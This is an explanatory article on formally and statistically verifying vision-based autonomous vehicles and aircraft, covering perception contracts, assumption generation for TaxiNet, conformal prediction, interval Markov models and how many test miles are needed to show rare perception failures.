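Suppose a car two metres wide is driving in a lane three metres wide. It stays between the lines as long as its centre is within 0.5 m of the middle. Let x be its true offset from the middle and y the offset that perception reports. At each step, the controller moves the car back by half the reported offset, while wind and the slope of the road push it up to 0.1 m either way. Ignoring the car's heading, the next offset is

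x′ = x − y/2 + w, where w is between −0.1 and 0.1

If the perception error is at most 0.3 m, a car that starts within 0.5 m of the middle of the lane stays within that distance. In the worst case, half of the car's old offset remains (0.25 m), half of the perception error is added (0.15 m), and the wind adds 0.1 m, for a total of 0.5 m. If M₁ is the controller together with the car's motion, A is the 0.3 m limit on perception error, and P is staying in the lane, this calculation proves ⟨A, M₁, P⟩.

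Next, suppose that fog makes the detector less accurate. Its error is at most 0.1 + 0.4F metres, where F runs from 0 in clear air to 1 in dense fog. The detector, M₂, therefore satisfies A as long as F is no higher than 0.5. The composition rule combines the two results:

⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

Here "true" means no assumption is needed, and ∥ means the two components run together. The car stays in its lane in fog of up to 0.5. In fog of 0.8, the error can reach 0.42 m, and a car already 0.5 m from the middle of the lane could end up 0.56 m from it.

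### When each component depends on the other

The rule requires the detector to satisfy A whatever the rest of the car does. But perception often works well only if the car is roughly where it should be. Suppose the detector's error stays below 0.3 m only while the car is in its lane, because further out the camera loses sight of one of the lines. Engineers can prove ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨P, M₂, A⟩, so each component meets its guarantee if the other does, but these two results don't show that the car stays in its lane. A car that is a metre off centre with a perception error of two metres contradicts neither result, because neither result's assumption holds.

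The argument becomes valid if it proceeds forward in time, one step at a time. The car starts in its lane. If it is in its lane at one step, the perception error at that step is at most 0.3 m, so it is still in its lane at the next step. By induction, it stays in its lane for the whole drive.

Two components that depend on each other at the same instant are harder to handle. For example, the detector might look for the lane where the map software places the car, while the map software places the car in the lane the detector reports. Each is right if the other is, but both can be off by one lane.

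*Refining Perception Contracts*, the study of vision-based landing, acknowledges an apparent circularity of this kind. Its error bound covers the states the aircraft can reach, and its proof uses that bound to show which states those are. The study avoids the circularity by starting from a very rough estimate of the reachable states and advancing the proof one time step at a time.

### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

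The 0.3-metre limit is stricter than necessary. If x is the car's true offset and y is the perceived offset, the car stays in its lane whenever y lies between 2x − 0.8 and 2x + 0.8. In the middle of the lane, perception can be wrong by 0.8 m in either direction. If the car is 0.5 m left of centre, perception can overstate the offset by 1.3 m but understate it by only 0.3 m. Requiring y to stay in this range is the weakest assumption that keeps the car in its lane, because it rules out only outputs that could take the car out.

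*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes weakest assumptions automatically. Its example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

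They put the controller and the aircraft's dynamics in M₁, and the camera and network in M₂. In the simplest version, they divide the taxiway into left, middle and right, and the heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible estimates. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. They first checked that M₁ is safe with perfect perception, then computed the assumption in four steps:

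1. Let perception output anything, and add an error state that M₁ enters when the aircraft breaks a safety rule.
2. Hide everything except the true positions and the estimates, which are what the two halves exchange.
3. Work backwards from the error state. If the aircraft's motion alone leads from some state to an error, mark that state as an error too, because no estimate can prevent it.
4. Forbid every sequence of estimates that could end in an error, and allow all others.

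The result allows for many perception errors. When the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight, any of the nine estimates is safe for one step. When it is on the right and pointing right, it must turn left at once, and only three of the nine estimates make the controller do that. One of those three wrongly places the aircraft in the middle of the taxiway, but this is harmless because the controller still turns left.

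The error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues publish, from running the network on 11,108 images, show that accuracy alone doesn't reveal how often the controller will turn the correct way. If position and heading errors are independent, as their model assumes, the network estimates both correctly only about 31% of the time when the aircraft is on the left and pointing left, but about 97% of its estimates still make the controller turn right, as it should. When the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network also estimates both correctly about 31% of the time, but only 74% of its estimates produce the correct turn.

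The assumptions are also small. In the simplest version, the assumption has 7 states, while the controller and dynamics have 99. With 101 positions instead of three, the assumption has 301 states, while the controller and dynamics have 92,709. A laptop computed the larger assumption in 82 seconds.

The composition rule then requires a proof that the network and camera satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They suggest using the assumption to test and train the network, or to build a monitor that stops the system when it receives a forbidden sequence of estimates. Because the monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, they compute a version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates.

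In the model, the monitored aircraft never broke a safety rule. The probability that the monitor would stop the aircraft approached 1 as runs grew longer, though much more slowly with a more accurate network. Stopping may be acceptable on a taxiway, but a car on a motorway needs a safe way to stop.

The monitor also relies heavily on the dynamics model, in which each command has exactly one result. Starting from a known position, the monitor can therefore compute the aircraft's position from the commands that the estimates trigger. Its seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. If a gust of wind pushed the real aircraft sideways, the position the monitor computes would be wrong.

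### Perception contracts

A weakest assumption takes no account of the network that will have to meet it. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed perception contracts, which also use data from the network. A contract gives a set K(x) of allowed perception outputs for each true state x. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state x and environment e that the contract covers, the real output h(x, e) is in K(x).
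- **Correctness:** the system stays safe even if perception returns any output in K(x) at each step.

In the lane example, K(x) could contain every offset within 0.3 m of x. This contract is correct, and the detector conforms to it in fog of up to 0.5. Widening the set to 0.5 m on either side of x would make the detector conform in all fog, but the car could then leave its lane. The developer therefore has to exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, improve the detector, or improve the controller.

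*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* built such sets for a simulated electric car that used a network called LaneNet to find its lane. The researchers divided the car's possible offsets and headings into 40 to 160 cells and collected at least 300 images for each, from three types of road by day and at dawn. In each cell, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's typical output, including any consistent bias, from the car's true offset and heading. An optimisation program then found the output closest to this prediction that could make the car violate the property to be proved. The allowed set is a ball around the prediction that stops just short of that output. The researchers then put the sets into the controller's C code and checked the property with a program verifier.

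Every such set is correct by construction, but the network's outputs may fall outside it. With the finest division, more than 90% of the outputs fell inside the allowed set in several cells, but few did in others, including those around the middle of the lane. The researchers had required that the car's tracking error never increase, and a car that is already centred can meet this requirement only if perception is almost perfect. They point out that the low rate there does little harm, because a centred car is in no danger.

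A usable bound on perception error depends on the safety property as much as on the network. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, note that a car that only has to stay within its lane can tolerate more error in the middle than at the edge. In their method, a learning program proposes a contract, which is a set of allowed outputs that includes every output the network has produced on sample images. A verifier then looks for an allowed output that would break the safety property, and the learning program uses any such counterexample to revise the contract.

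### Landing an aircraft

*Refining Perception Contracts* extends the method by searching for the environments in which a proof is possible. Its main example is a simulated aircraft that begins its approach at a height of 120 metres, 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. A network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and conventional software uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes as it descends. The environment has two variables, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

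The algorithm samples states and environments and runs the perception software on them. It fits one function to the typical output and another to the radius of the allowed set, chosen so that the set contains a desired share of the outputs. The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured share is likely to be from the true one. The researchers wanted the set to contain at least 90% of the outputs. They also wanted 99.9% confidence that the measured and true shares differed by at most one percentage point, which requires ln(1000)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500 samples. They used 40,000.

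The algorithm then calculates every path the aircraft could take if perception returned any allowed output. If any path leaves the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes environments in which perception performs badly, and builds a new contract. After 12 rounds, it had a correct contract with a measured conformance of 92.4%.

The search also showed when the perception software fails. It ruled out most very dim and very bright conditions, as well as some of nearly normal brightness where glare from the sun hid the runway markings. In some dim conditions, though, sunlight from the same angles helped enough for the software to work.

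The researchers tested the result with 30 random landings in the permitted environments, and all met the requirement. In the excluded environments, 8 of 10 landings failed. When they allowed a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm found a combination of starting positions and lighting from which all 30 test landings failed.

In another example, a drone had to fly through a series of gates in varying light and fog. Its perception was more erratic, so the researchers required only 70% conformance and measured 72.4%. All 20 test flights in the permitted environments succeeded, and 19 of the 20 flights outside them failed.

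Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, prove that the aircraft converges on its intended path, a stronger guarantee than staying inside fixed boxes. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, which measures distance from the path, and requires it to keep falling for every allowed perception output until the aircraft is close to the path. They applied the method to simulated images and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow, and found environments in which the proof works for both.

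Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported in January 2024 that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Boeing planned to try the method on an experimental aircraft later that year.

### Designing the controller around the error

Most of these studies take an existing controller and work out how much error it tolerates. In robust control, the designer starts with a bound on the measurement error and designs a controller to suit it. In the lane example, the designer could have the controller move the car back by the full reported offset instead of half. The next offset would then be at most the perception error plus 0.1 m, so the car would tolerate errors of up to 0.4 m and could drive in fog of up to 0.75. The steering would be harsher, though, because the car would react fully to every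 perception error.

No controller can do better in this example. If perception reports an offset of zero and may be wrong by 0.45 m, the car could be 0.45 m left or right of centre. The controller must use the same steering command in both cases, and any command leaves the car at least 0.45 m off centre in one of them. The wind then adds 0.1 m.

Sarah Dean and colleagues applied this approach to cameras. According to Miao and colleagues, Dean's group first designed a vision-based controller with a robust safety guarantee, using a simplified, linear model of the vehicle. Dean's group later introduced measurement-robust control barrier functions. A control barrier function is positive while the vehicle is safe and reaches zero at the edge of the safe region, and the controller may use only commands that keep the function from going below zero. The measurement-robust version adds a margin, so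 it allows only commands that are safe for every true state consistent with the measurement. These methods still need someone to supply the error bound. *Refining Perception Contracts* describes the errors in Dean and colleagues' work as simple, whereas the bound in a perception contract is derived from data and can vary with the state.

### Conformance is tested, not proved

Even when a contract is proved correct, engineers have to test whether perception conforms to it. The theorem behind the landing example requires every output to be in the allowed set, but the measured share was 92.4%. In the 30 successful test landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 outputs were in the set, which leaves about 400 outside it, or roughly 14 per landing. The theorem therefore didn't cover these landings as a group, and the evidence that they were safe comes from the simulations. Thirty successes in a row are compatible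 with a failure rate of almost 10%.

Miao and colleagues invert a perception contract at run time to infer which true states are possible given perception's output. Of the 45 scenarios that had been unsafe with learned perception, this made 33 safe. They attribute the other 12 failures to nonconformance, meaning that the true state was outside the inferred set.

The measured share also depends on which cases engineers sample. For the drone, it rose from 72.4% in the data used to build the contract to 93.6% on the test flights, although the contract and perception software were the same. It could also fall in a new setting. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* warns against treating the share as the probability that the system is safe, because nobody knows how the test distribution relates to real driving.

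The list of environments may also omit factors that matter, because Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the main ones that affect perception. A contract built by varying the light and the sun's angle gives no assurance about a dirty lens or a runway with fresh tyre marks, and collecting more samples with a clean lens doesn't help. In the lane example, an unlisted factor could double the detector's error in fog that the contract permits.

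Most of the case studies also concern the vehicle's own position relative to a lane, crop row, runway or gate. Missed objects fit less easily into a contract that applies to each output separately. If a car is 15 metres ahead, missing it for one frame may be harmless, but missing it for two seconds may be fatal. A contract that forbids every miss will be too strict for any real detector. The automata of Păsăreanu and colleagues can handle this better, because they describe sequences of outputs and could allow a few misses in a row.

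In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) try to avoid sampling by defining a mathematical mapping from states to images and bounding every image it can produce. These bounds let them enclose all the states the system can reach. They prove that the enclosures are sound and demonstrate them on benchmark control problems. For a real car, someone would still have to show that the mapping covers what the camera records. Other researchers describe errors by their probabilities instead of using a fixed bound, as in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025).

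### What a contract gives the tester

Mitra's group accepts that conformance cannot be proved, but Astorga and colleagues argue that a contract still defines exactly what engineers have to test. Testers can use it to mark each labelled image as a pass or a fail. Without a contract, a tester who finds that LaneNet is wrong by 25 cm cannot tell whether that error is acceptable. Engineers can use images from the field, generate artificial images of rare conditions, or search for an image that breaks the contract.

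Testing perception against a contract can also reveal errors that a test drive would miss. On a dry road, a car may recover from a perception error that would take it out of its lane on a wet road. If the test checks only whether the car stays in its lane, the dry-road drive passes, even though the perception output violates a contract that also covers wet roads. Testing against the contract requires an independent measurement of the true state, for example from extra position sensors on a test track.

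The reply makes a convincing case for contracts over testing without a criterion. The objection about unlisted environments still stands, because the tests can only cover conditions that someone thought to include. Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief technologist for AI, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine, naming the uncertainty in the engineers' own estimates as one of the biggest challenges.

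### What published proofs leave implicit

Contracts at least state the perception assumption explicitly. Li and colleagues' survey of 104 papers on cyber-physical systems found few assumptions about sensing and perception. Instead, assumptions about the mathematical model made up 53.8% of the labels. Most of these concerned how the researchers had simplified the system, and the rest mainly concerned whether the model matched reality. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, at 27%.

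Papers rarely made assumptions specific to neural networks, even when they used one. They tended to treat the network as just another smooth function, which makes it hard to tell whether a guarantee depends on that particular network. Many safety results also held only for certain starting states, as does the lane proof, which doesn't apply to a car that starts 0.7 m off centre.

The survey has limits. The researchers labelled the assumptions by hand, and they acknowledge that their broad category for simplifications may include some assumptions about perception. Their search favoured papers on modelling and verification, and page limits may have led authors to omit assumptions they had considered.

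Li and colleagues praise one paper for stating its sensing assumption in full, which is that at most k measurements may be missing in any window of m. They want others to specify limits on noise, delay and lost data, along with minimum detection rates for the objects that matter most to safety. They also ask for a short analysis of how the guarantee changes when perception gets worse. For example, if perception is wrong by at most ε metres, the original lane controller can keep the car within ε + 0.2 metres of the middle of the lane, so each extra 10 cm of perception error adds 10 cm to that bound.

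## What can be proved when perception errors are described by probabilities?

The lane-keeping proof assumed a fixed limit on how wrong perception can be. For a learned object detector, the only certain limit may be that it misses the object in every frame, which is too loose to prove safety. The problem is milder for measured quantities such as distance, but the largest error in a long test may be many times the usual one, and a longer test could reveal a larger one. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, point out that worst-case bounds may need strong assumptions, and they mention earlier work that chose its bound by hand and so could not give a formal guarantee.

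A stochastic model instead assigns a probability to each possible perception output for each true state. Engineers then prove an upper limit on the probability of a crash, rather than proving that the car never crashes.

### A braking model with five states

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle and runs its detector once per step. It starts 40 metres away, moving 20 metres per step. The first time the detector finds the obstacle, the car slows to 10 metres per step, and the second time, it stops. If the detector misses the obstacle, the car keeps its current speed. The detector becomes more reliable as the car gets closer.

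This is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state. The crash probability can be worked out backwards from the obstacle:

| Current state | Miss probability | After a detection | After a miss | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, slow | 0.05 | Stopped | Crash | 5% |
| 20 m, slow | 0.1 | Stopped | 10 m, slow | 0.5% |
| 30 m, slow | 0.2 | Stopped | 20 m, slow | 0.1% |
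| 20 m, fast | 0.1 | 10 m, slow | Crash | 14.5% |
| 40 m, fast | 0.3 | 30 m, slow | 20 m, fast | 4.4% |

For example, a car travelling fast 20 metres from the obstacle crashes at once with probability 0.1. Otherwise it reaches 10 metres at the slow speed, where the crash probability is 0.05, so the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. Almost all of the 4.4% crash probability at the start comes from approaches in which the detector misses the obstacle at 40 metres.

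### When one miss makes the next likelier

Now suppose a miss triples the probability of a miss at the next step, while a detection lowers it just enough to keep the overall miss rate at each distance the same. The crash probability rises from 4.4% to 9.9%, because a car is still going fast at 20 metres only if its detector missed the obstacle at 40, and for that car the miss probability is now 0.3 instead of 0.1. A test on separate images would give both detectors the same score. The model remains a Markov chain only if its state includes the last detection result.

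The simplest model of this kind has two states, "detected" and "missed". Let a be the probability that a miss follows a miss, and b the probability that a miss follows a detection. In the long run, the detector misses a share b/(1 − a + b) of frames, and a run of misses lasts 1/(1 − a) frames on average. If a and b are both 0.1, the detector misses 10% of frames and the average run lasts 1.1 frames. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.011, it still misses about 10% of frames, but the average run lasts 10 frames.

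In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues fed such a chain into Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light. Collisions fell as the detection rate rose to about 75% of frames, but higher rates did not reduce them further. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more, and the car could often avoid a collision at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

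The result was different for a pedestrian crossing the road. The simulated detector found the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated the detection as a new object. As the probability of this error approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake, much as in Tempe. A model that records only detections and misses would leave out this failure.

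### Probabilities known only within a range

Engineers estimate miss probabilities from a limited number of images, so an interval Markov decision process (IMDP) gives each probability a range. It also allows choices with no probability attached. For example, if the model records only that the car is between 30 and 40 metres away, the next step could take it into either of two distance bands. A program called a probabilistic model checker finds which choices and probabilities make a crash most likely, and which make it least likely.

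Suppose each miss probability in the braking model could be up to 50% higher or lower, so that the 0.1 at 20 metres could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15. The crash probability is then between 1.1% and 9.8%.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, developed a way to choose the ranges so that the true probability of safety falls inside the calculated one. They build the perception model in three steps:

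1. Divide the possible states, such as distances to the obstacle, into bins.
2. Count the detections in each bin and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, a confidence interval that contains the true average detection probability at least as often as stated. To be 95% confident in 20 bins at once, each interval needs 99.75% confidence.
3. Widen each interval, because the detection probability also varies within a bin. A logistic curve fitted to all the data gives an estimate of this variation, which they add at both ends.

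The third step makes it hard to choose a bin size. Suppose a detector's detection probability falls from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40. If it finds the obstacle in 50 of 100 images from a bin covering that range, the 95% interval is 40% to 60%. Adding the variation of 24 percentage points within the bin widens the interval to about 15% to 85%. A one-metre bin has almost no internal variation, but it might contain only ten images. With five detections, its interval is 19% to 81% before widening and about 16% to 84% afterwards, which is almost as wide as the interval for the ten-metre bin.

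Under the theorem, the true probability of safety lies within the model checker's range, with the chosen confidence. The theorem assumes that the model of the controller and the car's motion includes everything they could do, and that the widening in step 3 is at least as large as the real variation within each bin. The claim "provably conservative" therefore depends on this second assumption, which concerns the detector and which nobody has proved. Cleaveland and colleagues report that it largely held in their experiments and leave the theory to future work.

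The proof also assigns each state a single detection probability, regardless of what happened in earlier frames. In the braking model, clustered misses give 9.9%, just outside the range of 1.1% to 9.8%, because the probability of a second miss is 0.3 and the interval's upper limit is 0.15. More images of single moments would narrow the intervals but would not correct this problem.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on automatic braking for a stationary obstacle. The car started 50 metres away at 20 m/s and had to stay more than five metres from the obstacle. It braked lightly or fully, depending on its distance and speed, but only while it detected the obstacle. They first used a synthetic detector with a known detection probability, which fell to 50% at 35 metres. The calculated range contained the true safety probability at every bin width. Without the widening step, the range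 contained it only when the bins were very small.

The second detector, a version of the neural network YOLO11, had to detect a red Toyota Prius in CARLA. The researchers built the model from 181,000 images, collected during 500 approaches at a steady 6 m/s. They then ran the braking system 500 times and recorded 330 crashes, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The full method's range contained this whole interval at every bin width. An earlier method, which treats measured detection rates as exact, never produced a range that contained the true value.

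The braking system was plainly unsafe, so the experiment tests the calculation rather than the car. Images from slow approaches gave valid ranges for fast ones, which is encouraging, but the experiment used one obstacle in one simulator, and the ranges became very wide with large bins. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses similar intervals to restrict a system's actions while it runs.

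### Taking the result to a new environment

An interval model describes the environment its data came from. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* adds a check on whether it still applies elsewhere. The method uses three error probabilities:

- **α, for the model:** with confidence 1 − α, the intervals contain the true probabilities in the original environment.
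- **β, for safety:** a model checker proves that every system within the intervals is safe with probability at least 1 − β.
- **γ, for the new environment:** after seeing new data, engineers believe with probability 1 − γ that the new system also lies within the intervals.

Verification provides β without new data. Validation provides γ by applying Bayesian statistics to new data. Suppose the interval for the probability of detecting an obstacle at some distance is 80% to 95%. The engineers start by treating every detection rate as equally likely. If the detector then finds the obstacle in 45 of 50 new images, the probability that its true detection rate lies in the interval is about 92%. If it finds the obstacle in only 35, that probability is about 4%.

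Together, the results show with confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. If γ is 0.1 and β is 0.01, engineers can be 90% confident that at least 99% of runs will be safe. In the other 10% of cases, the proof gives no limit on the crash rate. α doesn't appear in this statement because the engineers compare the new data with the intervals directly, but it still affects the result. A smaller α gives wider intervals, which are more likely to fit the new environment but allow worse behaviour, and so lower the safety probability that the checker can prove.

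The difficult part is turning a confidence for each state into one for the whole system. The paper describes the lowest confidence among the states as a conservative choice, but uses the median because some states have too little data. The median could be high even if the fit is poor in almost half of the states, possibly including the most dangerous ones. Even the lowest confidence is too high for the theorem, which needs all the states to fit at once. If 100 states each fit with probability 99%, and the estimates are independent, the probability that all of them fit is about 37%.

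In a synthetic navigation task, the median confidence was between 65% and 78% for four data sets from the original environment. It was zero for ten environments with large added errors, where the success rate had dropped to about 50% or less. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not label them clearly, so the test doesn't show whether the method detects moderate deterioration.

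The second test was mountain car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The proof gave a 99.9% probability of reaching the top, but the published examples start near the top with the car already close to its maximum speed. Bin size also has a large effect. In the navigation task, halving the width of the bins raised the provable probability of safety from 4% to almost 100%, although the system had not changed.

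### Error sets with a chosen coverage

Conformal prediction builds a set around each output so that the set contains the true value with a chosen probability. It assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. It doesn't need a model of the network or an assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

Suppose engineers record 99 approaches to a parked car and take one distance reading at random from each. They sort the 99 errors by size and pick the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where N is the number of errors and α is the permitted failure probability. With α = 0.05, that is the 95th smallest. If this error is 1.8 metres and perception then reports a distance of 40 metres, the set runs from 38.2 to 41.8 metres.

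The method works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. With fewer than 19 approaches, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the set has to include every distance.

The 95% is an average over all conditions. If nine in ten approaches are in clear weather and the rest are in fog, the sets could be right 99% of the time in clear weather but only 59% of the time in fog and still reach 95% overall.

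A proof about an entire drive also needs the error bound to hold at every step, and successive frames are not exchangeable. Engineers can calibrate each step separately and divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. If the permitted probability is 5% over 90 steps, this requires at least 1,799 recorded drives. Alternatively, they can use the largest error in each drive as its score, but a single bad moment then determines the bound for the whole drive.

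Geng and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating a separate bound for each region of states, since perception error often depends more on where the car is than on the time. They then compute every state the car could reach if perception errors stay within these bounds. In the mountain car benchmark with blurred images, using seven regions made the reachable sets about 21% smaller in total than the best time-varying bounds did, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than with time-varying bounds.

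### When deployment differs from calibration

If fog doubles every distance error in the parked-car example, the 1.8-metre bound covers only the cases whose original error was below 0.9 metres. That might be 70% of cases instead of 95%, and the calculation would not reveal the drop. Geng and colleagues describe their blurred images as a distribution shift, but the images differed only from the network's training data. The conformal bound was calibrated on equally blurred images, so the experiment did not test it under a shift from its calibration data.

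Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a diffusion model to generate data for changed environments. They then enlarge the sets to allow for differences between the generated data and the real environment, so the guarantee depends on how large those differences can be.

A car's own driving can also cause the shift. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider a car that predicts a pedestrian's path. Engineers calibrate the prediction error while the car drives cautiously. The errors are small, so it seems safe for the car to leave less room. But the pedestrian reacts when the car comes closer, and the old calibration no longer applies. Recalibrating changes the car's plan again. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution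 shift and give conditions under which repeated recalibration converges. Perception errors can shift in the same way, since they also depend on how the car drives.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for a guarantee at every round, including those before the process settles. They start with a plan known to be safe, calibrate under that plan, and add a margin before changing it. If the calibrated radius around the predicted path is 0.8 metres and the new plan could shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 metres, the next radius is 1.1 metres. The method requires a limit on how strongly a pedestrian can respond to a small change in the car's motion. Such a limit is hard to justify for someone deciding whether to cross, because a slight change in the car's speed may determine whether they step out.

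### Where failures cost most

The models described so far cover single manoeuvres. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses a Markov model for 9,100 hours of motorway driving, more than a year of continuous driving. In the model, the car moves between normal driving and hazards, such as getting too close to the vehicle ahead. It may perceive a hazard immediately, late or not at all. German traffic recordings gave an average of 18 seconds between hazards, each lasting about four seconds.

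The probability of an accident over the whole period was almost 2% if perception overlooked one hazard in 10,000, and about 8% if it overlooked five in 10,000. False alarms made hardly any difference. But if the car failed to respond safely to one correctly perceived hazard in a million, the accident probability exceeded 80%.

That last comparison depends heavily on an unmeasured assumption about how often an overlooked hazard causes an accident. The car meets roughly 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours, so one failed response in a million means about 1.5 accidents. Overlooking one hazard in 10,000 means overlooking about 150, but the model assumes that only about one in 10,000 of those causes an accident. If it were one in 100, overlooked hazards would also cause about 1.5 accidents.

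*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) divides driving into eight states according to speed, braking, and whether the car is at an intersection. It recommends improving perception first for fast driving on open roads, then for fast driving at intersections, slow driving at intersections, and slow driving on open roads. Fast driving on open roads probably comes first because of how often cars brake there. The traffic data contained 2,870 changes from fast driving to fast braking on open roads, but only two within intersections.

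Planner failures again mattered most. When the researchers varied both kinds of failure, the results fell into two groups according to how often the planner mishandled a correctly perceived hazard. Changes to the other values had a negligible effect. The researchers tried a range of values for the rate at which hazards turn into accidents because they acknowledge that it may be impossible to measure accurately.

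The 2022 model also implies that how long perception overlooks a hazard has almost no effect on safety. This seems to contradict the car-following experiment by Piazzoni and colleagues, where long gaps in detection were the main danger. The results differ because the 2022 model assigns an overlooked hazard the same accident probability however long the miss lasts, whereas in the simulator the car kept moving towards the vehicle ahead throughout the gap.

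## How much testing would show that dangerous perception errors are rare enough?

A probabilistic model of perception needs measured error rates. A few thousand images may be enough to measure the rates of common errors. But the errors that would make a car unacceptable are so rare that a long test may end without one, and engineers then have to decide what that result shows about how often they occur.

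### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has a dangerous failure with probability p in any hour of driving, independently of every other hour. The probability that it drives m hours without a failure is (1 − p)ᵐ, which is close to e⁻ᵖᵐ when p is small. This probability drops to 5% when pm reaches 3.0. If the car completes m hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/m, because a higher p would have given it less than a 5% chance of doing so. Showing that p is at most 0.003 per hour requires a thousand hours without a failure, and showing that it is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour requires three billion.

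Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) note in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that requiring 99.99% confidence raises the factor from 3 to 9.2. A single failure during the test raises it from 3 to 4.7.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a related lemma in the RSS paper. If the probability of failure per trial, p, is below 0.1, a test of 1/p trials has at least a 13.5% chance (e⁻²) of producing no failures. For rare failures, the chance is about 37%. A test of that length cannot reliably distinguish the car from one that never fails. The researchers put the fatality rate of human drivers at 10⁻⁶ per hour and want automated cars to be a thousand times safer, at 10⁻⁹. At that rate, a test of 1/p hours at 30 mph would cover 30 billion miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the fatality rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 90 billion miles without a death.

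These formulas assume that the test resembles the driving the car will later do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a developer can easily accumulate miles on empty roads, where collisions are unlikely.

### Is one death in a billion hours the right target?

The RSS paper assumes the figure of 10⁻⁹ rather than deriving it. It calls it reasonable to assume that society will demand a thousandfold improvement, and cites aviation standards and the fatality rate of air bags as inspiration. According to the paper, 10⁻⁹ is also the probability that an aircraft's wing will spontaneously detach in flight. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, an American who drives 300 hours a year would go more than three million years, on average, before a fatal accident.

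Other starting points lead to different targets. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest making automated cars 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, but admit they have no deeper justification for those numbers. A hundredfold improvement would leave about 30 road deaths a year in Germany, compared with about four from lightning. BMW's criterion, that automated cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers, is even weaker. Werling and colleagues also mention a benchmark based on natural mortality, which comes to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths an hour for someone who drives 400 hours a year.

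The human baseline is uncertain too. German roads had 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres in 2019. At 50 km/h, that is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour, a fifth of the RSS paper's figure for human drivers.

The RSS paper introduces 10⁻⁹ per hour as a limit on deaths, then also applies it to every sensing mistake that makes a dangerous situation look safe or a safe one look dangerous. Most such mistakes kill nobody. If one in a hundred caused a death, a perception system could make one such mistake every ten million hours and still meet the limit on deaths. Weast chose that rate as the target for sensing failures.

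Choosing 10⁻⁹ sets a strict limit on acceptable risk, and that choice largely determines whether testing can succeed. Showing that a car matches the RSS paper's human fatality rate would take about 90 million miles without a death, a distance a large fleet can drive.

### What driverless fleets have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million three months earlier. At about 50 million miles a quarter, reaching 30 billion miles would take roughly 150 years, though a growing fleet would take less time.

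If misperception had caused no deaths in those 271 million miles, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such deaths would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. That is a third of the RSS paper's human rate, but above the German human rate and 330 times the 10⁻⁹ target.

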